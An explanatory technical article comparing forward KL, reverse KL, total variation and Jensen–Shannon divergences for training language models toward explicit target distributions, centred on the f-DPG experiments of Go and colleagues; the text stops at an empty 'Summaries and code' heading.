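# Jensen–Shannon, total variation, forward KL and reverse KL for matching a language model to an explicit target: what the comparisons found

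## Explicit target distributions and the four divergences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Aligning the model means changing these probabilities so that its output fits what people want. Most alignment methods use examples or rewards, and the model's final distribution is a by-product of training. In a smaller body of work, researchers first write a formula that scores any text and defines the distribution the model should have, then train the model until its probabilities come close to that target. The target distribution is p, the model in training is the policy, π, and the pretrained model from which training starts is the reference model, a.

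Forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation (TV) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) are four common measures of how close a policy π is to its target p. Each is zero exactly when π equals p, so the choice would make no difference for a perfectly flexible model with unlimited training, but real policies fall short of that. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out that when no parameter setting reproduces p, the best attainable policy can differ from one divergence to the next, and that some divergences may also be easier to minimise by gradient descent. They trained policies on the same targets with all four.

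### Three forms of target

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) treat alignment as a constraint problem. Their target is the distribution that satisfies the constraints with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, so that it keeps as much of that model's fluency and variety as the constraints allow.

Where the requirement is a yes-or-no matter, let b(x) be 1 if text x passes and 0 if it fails. The target is then a filter:

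p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For a filter, Z is the share of the reference model's texts that pass, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. In one task, Go and colleagues required the word "amazing". Their reference model, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, produces it in about one text in a thousand, so Z is about 0.001. Texts without the word fall to probability zero, each text with it becomes about a thousand times more probable, and the relative probabilities among passing texts stay the same.

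Other preferences come in degrees, and a reward r(x) expresses them better. The reward-tilted target is

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where a smaller β gives the reward more force. For a sentiment task Go and colleagues took r(x) to be the logarithm of the probability φ(x) that a sentiment classifier returns, with β = 0.1. The tilt then amounts to multiplying a(x) by φ(x) to the tenth power, so a text that scores 0.5 keeps about a thousandth of the weight of a text that scores 1. If the reward is itself 0 or 1, passing texts gain a factor of exp(1/β) over failing ones, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the target tends to the filter as β goes to zero. At any positive β, though, failing texts keep some probability, and this turns out to decide whether reverse KL is usable at all.

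There are also requirements that no score for a single text can express. Someone may want half of all generated biographies to be about women, and a single biography is neither balanced nor unbalanced. For these cases Khalifa and colleagues define features φᵢ(x), for instance 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, state the average that each feature should have, and arrive at an exponential-family target:

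p(x) = a(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …) / Z

The desired averages determine the coefficients λ. If 10% of the reference model's texts have the feature and the goal is 50%, λ must be ln 9, about 2.2, because multiplying the weight of those texts by nine makes their total weight equal to that of the other 90%. With several features, λ can't be calculated this directly. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from a, weight each text by exp(λ·φ(x)), compute the weighted averages of the features, and adjust λ by gradient descent until the squared error falls below 0.01.

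The exponential-family and reward-tilted formulas have the same algebraic shape. What separates them is where the coefficient comes from: λ is the solution to a stated goal, while β is a free setting that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe as "without a clear meaning". A short identity shows why the filter and the exponential-family target are the closest distributions to a that meet their constraints. For any distribution c that meets the same constraints,

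KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

and since KL(c‖p) is never negative, no such c lies nearer to a than p does.

Scoring a given text with any of these formulas is easy, but generating one is hard. Token-by-token generation would require the total target probability of every possible continuation at each step, which the formula does not supply. For a filter, one can sample from the reference model and discard the texts that fail, but the word "Wikileaks", another constraint in the 2023 study, appears in only about eight texts per million, so it takes about 125,000 drafts to get each text kept. This is why researchers want to train a policy that produces suitable texts directly. In tasks with a prompt, such as summarisation, each prompt has its own target and Z, and the training loss is the average divergence over prompts.

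### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as reverse-KL matching

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used alignment method, has no visible target distribution. Developers fit a reward model to human choices between texts and then train the policy to maximise the average reward minus β·KL(π‖a), a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Yet putting the reward-tilted target into the definition of reverse KL gives, in two lines,

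KL(π‖p) = E_π[ log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z ]

= log Z − (1/β) · E_π[ r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) ]

where E_π is the average over texts drawn from the policy. The last average is the RLHF objective. Neither Z nor β depends on the policy, so whatever maximises the penalised reward also minimises the reverse KL to the reward-tilted target. Korbak and colleagues proved this for language models in 2022; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which reproduces the proof, describes it as a known result from the older literature that treats control as probabilistic inference.

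The derivation involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty KL(π‖a) measures distance from the reference model, and KL(π‖p) measures distance from the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish the two and point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text. They also argue for choosing the target separately from the method of approximating it, because either choice can make a model fail. A reward-tilted target therefore doesn't require reverse KL, so one can keep the RLHF target and train towards it with JS.

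### The four divergences

All four measures belong to the family of f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator, and define

D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) )

A text contributes nothing if π and p give it the same probability. If p(x) is zero and π(x) is not, the ratio is infinite, and by convention the text contributes π(x) times f′(∞), the slope that f approaches as the ratio grows. This slope is finite for some generators and infinite for others. Below, logarithms are natural, t is π(x)/p(x), and m is the equal mixture of p and π.

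| Divergence | Definition | Generator f(t) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖π) | Σ p log(p/π) | −log t | 0 to ∞ |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖p) | Σ π log(π/p) | t log t | 0 to ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ Σ ∣p − π∣ | ½ ∣1 − t∣ | 0 to 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(π‖m) | ½ [ t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) ] | 0 to ln 2 |

The JS row follows the usual definition, as in *On f-Divergences* (2018). Go and colleagues use a generator without the leading ½, so their JS values are twice the usual ones. By the range formula in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), their upper limit is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) instead of the usual ln 2 (about 0.69). The constant factor does not change where the minimum is, but their JS curves need to be halved before they are compared with figures from other papers.

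An example with only two possible texts shows how the measures differ. If the target p gives each text probability 0.5 and the model π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, forward KL is 0.51, reverse KL 0.37, TV 0.40 and JS 0.10. If π gives the second text zero probability, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69, TV to 0.50 and JS to 0.22. If instead p puts all its probability on the first text and π is split evenly, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is 0.69, while TV and JS stay at 0.50 and 0.22 because they are symmetric. Reverse KL is also infinite for every filter target, because the target gives zero probability to texts that fail the filter, while a standard language model gives some probability to every text. Go and colleagues therefore could neither train with reverse KL nor measure it on their filter targets.

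The literature often describes this asymmetry with the terms "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking". A mass-covering divergence leads the policy to put probability wherever the target has some, even if part of it falls on texts that the target makes unlikely. A mode-seeking divergence leads the policy to concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions (its modes) and leave out others. Forward KL is the standard example of a mass-covering divergence, and reverse KL of a mode-seeking one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cites textbook and survey accounts of this contrast by Bishop and Minka. Both divergences are already in regular use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning on example texts minimises forward KL and that KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL.

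### The f-DPG gradient and training loop

To minimise a divergence by gradient descent one needs its slope with respect to the policy's parameters, computed from texts that one can actually draw. Samples from p are not available, but samples from π are. Each term p·f(π/p) has the gradient f′(π/p)∇π, and ∇π equals π∇log π, so the sum over all texts becomes an average over the policy's own output:

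∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇log π(x) ]

Go and colleagues prove this for any f-divergence, including for targets that give some texts zero probability. They call the resulting method f-DPG, after the earlier distributional policy gradient (DPG), which covered only forward KL. The formula resembles the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, with −f′(π(x)/p(x)), which they call the pseudo-reward, in place of the reward. Unlike a standard reward, the pseudo-reward changes whenever the policy does. For forward KL it is p(x)/π(x), which always averages 1 under a policy that gives every text some probability, so there would be nothing to gain from maximising that average.

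Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a text x from the current policy.
2. Compute P(x), the numerator of the target formula, and divide it by π(x). The running mean of this ratio over all samples so far is the estimate of Z.
3. Set p(x) = P(x)/Z, compute the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)), and subtract a baseline.
4. Move the parameters along ∇log π(x), scaled by the learning rate and the result of step 3. A positive result makes x more probable, a negative one less.

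Step 2 is a case of importance sampling, the estimation of a quantity under one distribution from samples of another. The average of P(x)/π(x) under the policy is exactly Z, whichever version of the policy drew the text, so old samples stay useful as training goes on. The baseline in step 3 is a constant that reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log π(x) averages to zero under π. Go and colleagues use a moving average of past pseudo-rewards, except for forward KL, where they subtract the known average of 1. (Readers who implement the method from the paper should note that its algorithm listing has f′ with a plus sign in the update, which would increase the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues give the formula with the correct sign.)

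The choice of divergence affects this loop only through the pseudo-reward. The pseudo-rewards can be compared on four texts: one that is 100 times as likely under the target as under the policy, one that is equally likely under both, one that is a hundredth as likely under the target, and one that has zero probability under the target.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | p/π = 100 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 0.01 | p = 0 |
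|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | 3.6 | −1 | −5.6 | −∞ |
| TV | +0.5 or −0.5 | +0.5 | undefined (kink) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| JS (Go et al.'s scale) | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Only differences within a row matter, since a baseline can shift the whole row. If each row is set to zero at p/π = 1, forward KL gives +99 for the under-produced text and −0.99 for the over-produced text, while reverse KL gives +4.6 and −4.6. With forward KL, one rare text that the policy under-produces can therefore outweigh dozens of ordinary ones in a batch, and the downward push on unwanted texts is weak. With reverse KL, the downward push has no limit. TV gives the same size of push however large the mismatch is. JS grows logarithmically for under-produced texts, much as reverse KL does, and levels off at −0.69 for over-produced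 ones.

Go and colleagues offer these curves as a plausible explanation of their results. They say that forward KL is sensitive to sampling noise, reverse KL can collapse the policy onto part of the target, TV becomes noisy once π is near p, and JS gives smooth and robust pseudo-rewards in both directions. That description of JS is fair relative to the other three, although its pseudo-reward has no upper bound. After experiments on thirteen alignment tasks, they concluded that there is "no universally optimal objective" and that JS is "a reasonable default choice".

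## What the mathematics predicts about the choice

A policy's model family is the set of distributions it can produce over all settings of its parameters. The family is well-specified if it contains the target and mis-specified if it doesn't. In a well-specified family, all four divergences have the same minimum, the target itself, so any difference between the finished policies must come from optimisation, such as noisy gradients or training that gets stuck. Go and colleagues saw such differences when they trained towards a target that their model could represent. In a mis-specified family, even perfect optimisation can lead to different policies, because the divergences can rank the available policies differently.

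### Different minima when the target is out of reach

Suppose there are three possible texts, the target is p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and the family contains only two policies. Policy A = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) produces the first text almost every time. Policy B = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) spreads probability almost evenly, so it produces the third text far too often.

| Divergence from p | A | B | Closer policy |
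|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.24 | 0.32 | B |
| Reverse KL | 0.58 | 0.67 | A |
| TV | 0.47 | 0.31 | B |
| JS | 0.17 | 0.10 | B |

Forward KL weights each text by its target probability, so A's low probability on the second text alone adds 1.57 to its total. Reverse KL weights each text by the policy's probability, so B's excess probability on the third text adds 0.93. A small change in the target can reverse the ranking under reverse KL. If the target gives the third text 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the other two 0.48 each, reverse KL also favours B, with 0.46 against A's 0.59. "Mode-seeking" therefore describes a tendency whose strength depends on how improbable the target makes the texts outside its modes.

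In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026), who also co-authored the f-DPG paper, studied a language model small enough that he could compute every probability exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens, each text is three tokens long, and a text passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It therefore chooses the third token without using the first, so it cannot represent the filter target. About 35% of the reference model's texts pass.

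The best bigram policy by forward KL passes 39% of the time and has a forward KL of 1.02. The best by TV, which Dymetman could only estimate, has a TV of about 0.37. For reverse KL, he used the reward-tilted target and kept lowering β. The resulting policy almost always passes, but its TV from the filter is 0.67 and its forward KL is 6.3. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token, which a bigram model can produce by copying. At β = 0.01, it puts 99.6% on one text.

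Dymetman treats this as a failure of the reverse-KL objective, since the same family contains policies much closer to the filter. He is right if closeness is measured by TV or forward KL. But the forward-KL policy fails the check 61% of the time, so a user who needs one valid text would be better off with the collapsed policy. No policy in this family provides both validity and variety, so the user gives up one or the other depending on which divergence they choose. The example doesn't include a JS policy, so we can't tell from it where JS would fall between the two.

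For forward KL there is a more general prediction about variety. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, study models whose last step is a linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Standard language models have this form. At any minimum of forward KL, averaged over the contexts used in training,

H(π) = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

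where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. The policy ends up more random than the target, by exactly the divergence that training could not remove. The reason is that such a model can always scale all its scores up or down together. At the minimum this scaling must leave the loss unchanged to first order, which is true only if log π has the same average under p and under π.

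No such rule holds for reverse KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, which has a 64-token vocabulary, reverse KL usually pushed the model's entropy below the target's, but raised it above the target's once the task became too hard for the model. Zucchet and Linderman also tried a generalised JS with an adjustable weight between the two KLs. At convergence, entropy dropped abruptly as they moved the weight from one end to the other, so an intermediate divergence does not guarantee an intermediate policy.

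### Near agreement close to the target

Once the policy is close to the target, most of these differences disappear. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, derives the approximation

D_f(π‖p) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σₓ (π(x) − p(x))² / p(x)

for any generator f with a continuous second derivative. The sum is the same for every divergence, and only the curvature f″(1) differs. It is 1 for both KLs and ¼ for JS (½ on the scale of Go and colleagues). Near the target, then, JS has a quarter of the KL gradient, pointing in the same direction, and a larger learning rate makes up the difference.

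If the target gives two texts probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, forward KL is 0.0204, reverse KL is 0.0201, four times JS is 0.0202, and TV is 0.1. When the policy's error on each text shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the first three fall about a hundredfold, while TV falls only tenfold.

TV is the exception because its generator, ½∣1 − t∣, has a corner at t = 1 and so no second derivative there. For a text with p/π = 1.1, the pseudo-reward relative to its value at the target is 0.10 for forward KL, 0.095 for reverse KL and 0.098 for rescaled JS. At p/π = 1.01 all three are about 0.01, so the updates shrink as the policy approaches the target. TV's pseudo-reward is +0.5 in both cases. A policy close to its target therefore still gets pseudo-rewards of full size, positive and negative, and at a fixed learning rate it keeps overshooting. This fits the noisy TV training that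 Go and colleagues reported near the target.

The corresponding theorem in *f-divergence Inequalities* requires even the largest probability ratio to approach 1, which is a severe condition for whole texts. If p/π is 1.05 at each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the text is about 130. Zucchet and Linderman apply the result to next-token distributions, where this condition is more plausible, and conclude that the choice of divergence matters only if the model cannot represent its target or starts far from it. f-DPG compares the probabilities of complete texts, so the policy may be too far from the target for the divergences to agree, even when its token probabilities look accurate.

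### Targets that rule texts out

A policy can miss a filter target by dropping some of the passing texts or by putting probability on failing ones. In the table, each error involves 10% of the probability, and the other texts keep their correct relative probabilities.

| Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops passing texts that make up 10% of the target | ∞ | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
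| Spends 10% of its probability on failing texts | 0.11 | ∞ | 0.10 | 0.036 |

A softmax model gives every text some probability, so its forward KL is finite, though sometimes large. For the same reason, its reverse KL is always infinite, so a policy that passes 99.99% of the time scores no better than the untrained reference model. TV and JS are finite in both rows and treat the two errors alike.

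Shannon points out that, after scaling, the f″ of JS is the harmonic mean of those of forward and reverse KL. This makes JS symmetric. Because a harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller value, JS also follows whichever KL is milder at each end, which is reverse KL for under-produced texts and forward KL for over-produced texts. A JS-trained policy should therefore avoid the extremes of both KLs but tolerate moderate under- or over-production.

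Researchers who want to use reverse KL for a yes-or-no requirement usually take the reward-tilted target with a small β instead. Dymetman proves that this target approaches the filter in forward KL as well as in TV as β goes to zero. At a given β, the TV between the two targets is the share of failing texts that the tilted one still contains:

(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z·exp(1/β))

At β = 0.1, 4% of the tilted target's probability is on text without the word "amazing", compared with 85% for the much rarer "Wikileaks". The same β therefore gives something close to a filter in the first task but not in the second. An experiment that compares reverse KL on a tilted target with JS on a filter changes both the divergence and the target.

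### Bounds between the divergences

Some results carry over from one divergence to another without any experiment. The best known is Pinsker's inequality, which *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013) gives in the form

KL ≥ 2·TV²

TV is symmetric, so this holds for forward and reverse KL alike. For JS, bounds collected in *f-divergence Inequalities* become, in the scale used here,

½·TV² ≤ JS ≤ ln 2 · TV

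A KL of 0.02 in either direction guarantees a TV of at most 0.10 and a JS of at most 0.07. The guarantee is useful only when KL is small. Once KL exceeds 2, the upper bound on TV from Pinsker's inequality is above 1, which is no restriction because TV never exceeds 1. Forward KL for the "amazing" filter starts at 6.9, so the bound is initially uninformative there.

Policies with low TV and JS can still have a large KL in one direction or both. Suppose 1% of the target's probability lies on a group of texts to which the policy gives a total probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, which is easy to reach when probabilities multiply over hundreds of tokens. TV is then 0.01 and JS 0.003, but forward KL is 1.9.

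When there are few possible outcomes, a small TV can also guarantee a small reverse KL. If p_min is the target's smallest probability, then KL(π‖p) ≤ 4·TV²/p_min. For example, with five answer categories, the rarest at 10%, a TV of 0.05 keeps reverse KL below 0.1. For whole texts, p_min is so small that the bound is too loose to be useful. The four divergences should therefore agree more closely on categorical targets than on open-ended text.

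TV and JS go to zero together, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. Moving a two-text policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) and leaking 10% of its probability onto forbidden texts both give a TV of 0.10. JS is 0.005 in the first case and 0.036 in the second.

### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results gives the size of the gap between a real language model and its target. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model that generates token by token can match the filtered distribution. Researchers suspect the same is true for a requirement as ordinary as containing a particular word, but they have not proved it. He lists as an open problem the question of what each divergence guarantees when the model cannot match the target.

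Even in a model family that contains the target, reaching the minimum the divergences share can depend on the path of training. Dymetman repeated his miniature experiment with a model that conditions on both preceding tokens and can therefore represent the target, using exact gradients to avoid sampling noise. At small β the reverse-KL policy still collapsed, because the early pressure to pass the check drove it towards a single text before it could get near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely prevented this.

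JS may have its own weakness far from the target, where it is nearly flat. In the "amazing" task it starts at 0.689, just below its ceiling of 0.693. If the policy doubles its use of the word from 0.1% to 0.2% of texts, forward KL falls by 0.69 and JS by only 0.003. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this flatness in generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn against a second network trained to tell their output from real data. The original JS gradient performs poorly there, and practitioners usually replace it with another. Shannon and colleagues prove that the replacement minimises a different divergence, similar to reverse KL.

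The difficulty may not carry over to f-DPG, which computes p/π from a formula instead of using a second network. At the first step of training towards a filter, the policy equals the reference model, so p/π is either 1/Z or zero. For "amazing", the pseudo-reward is then 1,000 or 0 with forward KL, 6.2 or −0.7 with JS, and 0.5 or −0.5 with TV. Once the average is subtracted, these are the same signal at three scales. An optimiser that rescales its gradients, such as Adam, would take nearly the same first step with each. The three methods start to differ only later, as the values of p/π spread out, and how much they differ depends on which texts the policy happens to sample.

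## The 2023 experiment on thirteen tasks

The case for JS as a default began with experiments that Go and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. For each task, they fixed a target and a starting model, then used the f-DPG loop to train a separate policy with each divergence. They call the four versions KL-DPG (forward KL), RKL-DPG (reverse KL), TV-DPG and JS-DPG.

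The thirteen tasks overlap a good deal. Eight require the text to contain a particular word, but only four words are used, each once with a filter target and once with a reward-tilted target. The goals of the other five are positive sentiment, gender balance in biographies, more favourable text about Muslims, factual summaries, and Python code that compiles.

### Models, settings and measures

| Task | Starting model | Target | Maximum tokens | Texts per batch | Epochs |
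|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 small | Reward-tilted | 40 | 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Four words | GPT-2 small | Filter | 40 | 258 | 5,000 |
| Four words | GPT-2 small | Reward-tilted | 40 | 258 | 5,000 |
| Gender balance and science | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on biographies | Exponential-family | 40 | 258 | 1,000 |
| Religious regard | GPT-2 small | Exponential-family | 40 | 2,048 | 1,000 |
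| Factual summaries | T5-small | Filter, one per source article | 128 | 258 | 2,000 |
| Compilable code | GPT-Neo-125M | Filter, one per function signature | 128 | 258 | 2,000 |

The models were small and the texts were short, at 40 tokens or about 30 English words. The longest run took about two days on Nvidia V100 hardware. Reverse KL is infinite on filter targets, so RKL-DPG could run on only seven of the thirteen tasks. On the other six, the experiment compared JS only with forward KL and TV.

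Go and colleagues searched for good training settings with KL-DPG, then used them for all four versions. They point out that this gave an initial advantage to KL-DPG, the existing forward KL method they hoped to improve on. That makes a JS win over forward KL more convincing. It gives much less support to comparisons among JS, TV and reverse KL, because the settings weren't tuned for any of the three. A learning rate that suits forward KL may happen to suit one of them better than another, and with a fixed number of epochs, a version that learns more slowly finishes further from the target.

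The experiment tracked eight measures during training. Four were the divergences, estimated for every policy by importance sampling, so readers can check whether a policy trained on JS also gets closer to the target in forward KL. The others were KL(π‖a), which is the distance from the reference model; the alignment score, which is the policy's average on the feature that the target promotes; entropy, as a measure of diversity; and the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards within a batch. This standard deviation roughly indicates gradient noise, although it also depends on the scale of each pseudo-reward.

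The results are mostly learning curves. Final numbers appear only in two appendix tables, one for the sentiment task and one for the word tasks. For the rest of the comparison, readers have only the curves and Go and colleagues' descriptions of them.

### Positive sentiment

In the sentiment task, the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score φ(x), with β = 0.1. Go and colleagues justify the logarithm by the way developers train reward models. The usual assumption is that a person who chooses among several texts picks text xᵢ with probability

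exp(r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ))

If people choose in proportion to φ, setting r = log φ turns this expression into φ(xᵢ) / Σⱼ φ(xⱼ), which matches their choice probabilities. An ideal reward model trained on their choices would therefore learn the log of the classifier's probability as its reward.

Because the target is reward-tilted, the task compares the standard RLHF objective, reverse KL, with three alternatives on the standard RLHF target.

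RKL-DPG reached by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest alignment score. It did poorly on forward KL, TV and JS, moved a long way from the reference model, and lost entropy. The other three versions reduced all four divergences, and JS-DPG did best overall. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the divergences lead to different policies.

The pseudo-rewards suggest why. Suppose the classifier scores one text 1 and another 0.01, and the reference model finds both equally likely. The tilt raises the scores to the tenth power, so the target makes the second text 10²⁰ times less likely than the first. At the start of training, the second text's reverse-KL pseudo-reward is therefore lower by the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 46. Under JS, its pseudo-reward can't fall below −0.69. Go and colleagues connect RKL-DPG's strong reaction to improbable texts with an early spike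 in the spread of its pseudo-rewards and with its later concentration on part of the target.

By the same arithmetic, reverse KL heavily penalizes the other policies. If a tenth of a policy's texts had a score of 0.01, the reward term for those texts alone would add about 4.6 to its reverse KL. The plotted values range from about 5 to 30.

JS-DPG was still far from the target, with plotted TV values between about 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 means no overlap. Go and colleagues also print six sample texts for each version. All six from RKL-DPG have a sentiment score of 1.00, while three of the six from JS-DPG score 0.06 or less. A text that scores 0.06 has less than a trillionth of the weight under the target that it would have with a score of 1, so such texts should almost never appear. Six samples are very few, but they are consistent with the TV values and with JS only weakly reducing the probability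 of over-produced texts. A developer who needs every text to be positive would have reason to choose the RKL-DPG policy, even though it matches the target less well on three of the four divergences.

The appendix gives further measures of the texts. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the sampled texts overlap in sequences of up to five words, so a lower value means more variety between texts. Distinct-1 measures the variety of words within a text. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate model, Distil-GPT-2, predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

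| Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 159.09 ± 9.58 | 151.04 ± 7.99 | 157.60 ± 8.91 | 158.04 ± 8.62 |
| Self-BLEU-5 | 0.62 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.01 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 58.87 ± 7.48 | 53.15 ± 4.14 | 59.48 ± 5.25 | 59.67 ± 6.23 |

Go and colleagues describe the entropy as normalised by the number of tokens, but these values must be totals for a whole text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which limits entropy to 10.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) per token. Dividing the values by 40 tokens gives a plausible 3.8 to 4.0 nats per token.

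Reverse KL differs clearly from the other three divergences in this table. Its entropy is 8 nats below that of forward KL, roughly equivalent to choosing from 3,000 times fewer texts. The reported spreads for entropy are as large as that gap, so Self-BLEU-5 is better evidence: reverse KL scores 0.05 to 0.08 above the others, with spreads of only 0.01. Its texts repeat one another more but are also easier to predict, which Go and colleagues take as a sign that the policy writes good texts from a limited part of the target. There is little reason in the table to choose between JS, TV and forward KL. JS has better divergence curves in this task, but its text was not visibly more varied or fluent.

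### Four rare words

Besides "amazing" and "Wikileaks", the required words are "restaurant", which GPT-2 small uses in about six texts in 10,000, and "amusing", which it uses in about six in 100,000. With 258 texts in a batch, the model before fine-tuning produces "amazing" about once every four batches and "Wikileaks" about once every 480.

Go and colleagues averaged the learning curves over the four words. With both kinds of target, every version brought the policy closer to the target by every divergence that could be measured, and policies that came closer also used the required word more often. KL-DPG was the weakest version, even when measured by forward KL, which it minimises.

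If KL-DPG ends with a higher forward KL than JS-DPG, it has not reached its own minimum. That minimum is by definition at least as low as the forward KL of any policy that another objective can find. The gap must therefore come from training, not from a difference between the minima of the divergences. Go and colleagues suspect the high variance of KL-DPG's pseudo-rewards. The result supports JS as easier to optimise under these settings, but it does not show whether a fully trained JS policy would be better than a fully trained forward-KL policy.

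The appendix table shows how often the policies produced the required word after training. The third column below gives the range from the average minus the reported spread to the average plus the spread. The reported spreads for Self-BLEU-5 and Distinct-1 are all 0.02 or less.

| Objective | Success rate | Range | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.66 ± 0.14 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 79.53 ± 8.80 |
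| TV | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.48–0.72 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 80.52 ± 8.79 |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.40–0.80 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 79.49 ± 7.79 |
| Forward KL | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 90.59 ± 11.74 |

JS has the highest average, but its range overlaps with all the others. The reverse KL range contains the entire JS and TV ranges. Even forward KL reaches 0.54, just above the lower end of the JS range at 0.52.

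The paper doesn't define the spreads, so it is unclear how much this overlap matters. They could describe variation between training runs, between words or between batches of sampled text. If they are standard deviations over three independent runs, JS leads forward KL by about 2.2 standard errors, TV by 0.6 and reverse KL by 0.4, which is moderate evidence that JS beats forward KL and practically none that it beats TV or reverse KL. If the spreads are between words, the overlap is less informative, because some words are much harder than others and one would need to compare the objectives word by word.

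The table's reverse KL row can only come from the reward-tilted targets, but the other rows could also include the filter targets. The correct success rate is 100% on a filter target but lower on a tilted one, and it can be much lower for rare words. If β is 0.1, as in the sentiment task, a policy that matched its target exactly would use "amazing" in 96% of texts, "restaurant" in 93%, "amusing" in 57% and "Wikileaks" in 15%. These average 65%, almost the same as the 66% for JS. So if the table covers only tilted targets, the JS policies are already at about the right average rate, and a higher rate would not have been an improvement.

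RKL-DPG again tended to have lower entropy, but its sampled texts were no less varied than the others by Self-BLEU-5, so its loss of diversity in the sentiment task did not fully carry over to the word tasks. KL-DPG's texts had a higher perplexity under Distil-GPT-2, at 91 against about 80 for the other three, though the reported ranges again overlap.

### Gender balance and religious regard

For the biography task, Go and colleagues wanted half the texts to contain more female than male pronouns and all of them to contain at least one word from a list about science. The starting model was a GPT-2 already trained to write Wikipedia-style biographies. Khalifa and colleagues had earlier used forward KL for this kind of task.

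RKL-DPG can be used with the science requirement because the target is an exponential family with a finite coefficient on the science feature. Texts without a science word therefore keep a small probability, and reverse KL stays finite. Only an infinite coefficient would make every text contain a science word. The requirement would then act as a filter, giving all other texts zero probability and ruling out reverse KL.

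Reverse KL gave the best results of the four. All the alternatives beat KL-DPG, and RKL-DPG came closest to making every biography mention science, apparently with some loss of entropy. Reverse KL strongly penalizes texts with very low target probability, which is useful when nearly all of the task consists of removing such texts. JS lacks that strong penalty, and it came behind reverse KL in this task.

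The regard task concerns how GPT-2 continues prompts about religious groups. A classifier rates how favourably each text portrays the group, and before training the average score was 0.385 for Muslims and 0.568 for Christians. Go and colleagues set 0.568 as the desired average for Muslims. Training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.677 to 0.801 on average, closing a little under 40% of the gap to parity.

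Here the reference model was close to the target from the start. The plotted forward-KL values lie between about 0.03 and 0.08, compared with roughly 1 to 2.5 in the sentiment task. TV's pseudo-rewards have a fixed size, which should cause trouble this close to the target. TV-DPG did show highly variable pseudo-rewards, and it converged to a worse policy than it might have. Go and colleagues don't say which of the other three divergences did best.

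(The plots for this task also clear up a question of scale. The formula for JS in the paper lacks the usual factor of ½, and on that scale JS can never be smaller than the square of TV. TV reaches about 0.18 in the plots, which would require a JS of at least 0.032, but the JS axis ends not far above 0.02. The sentiment plots have the same mismatch. The curves therefore appear to use the standard definition, and one can compare them with values from other papers without halving them.)

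### Summaries and code

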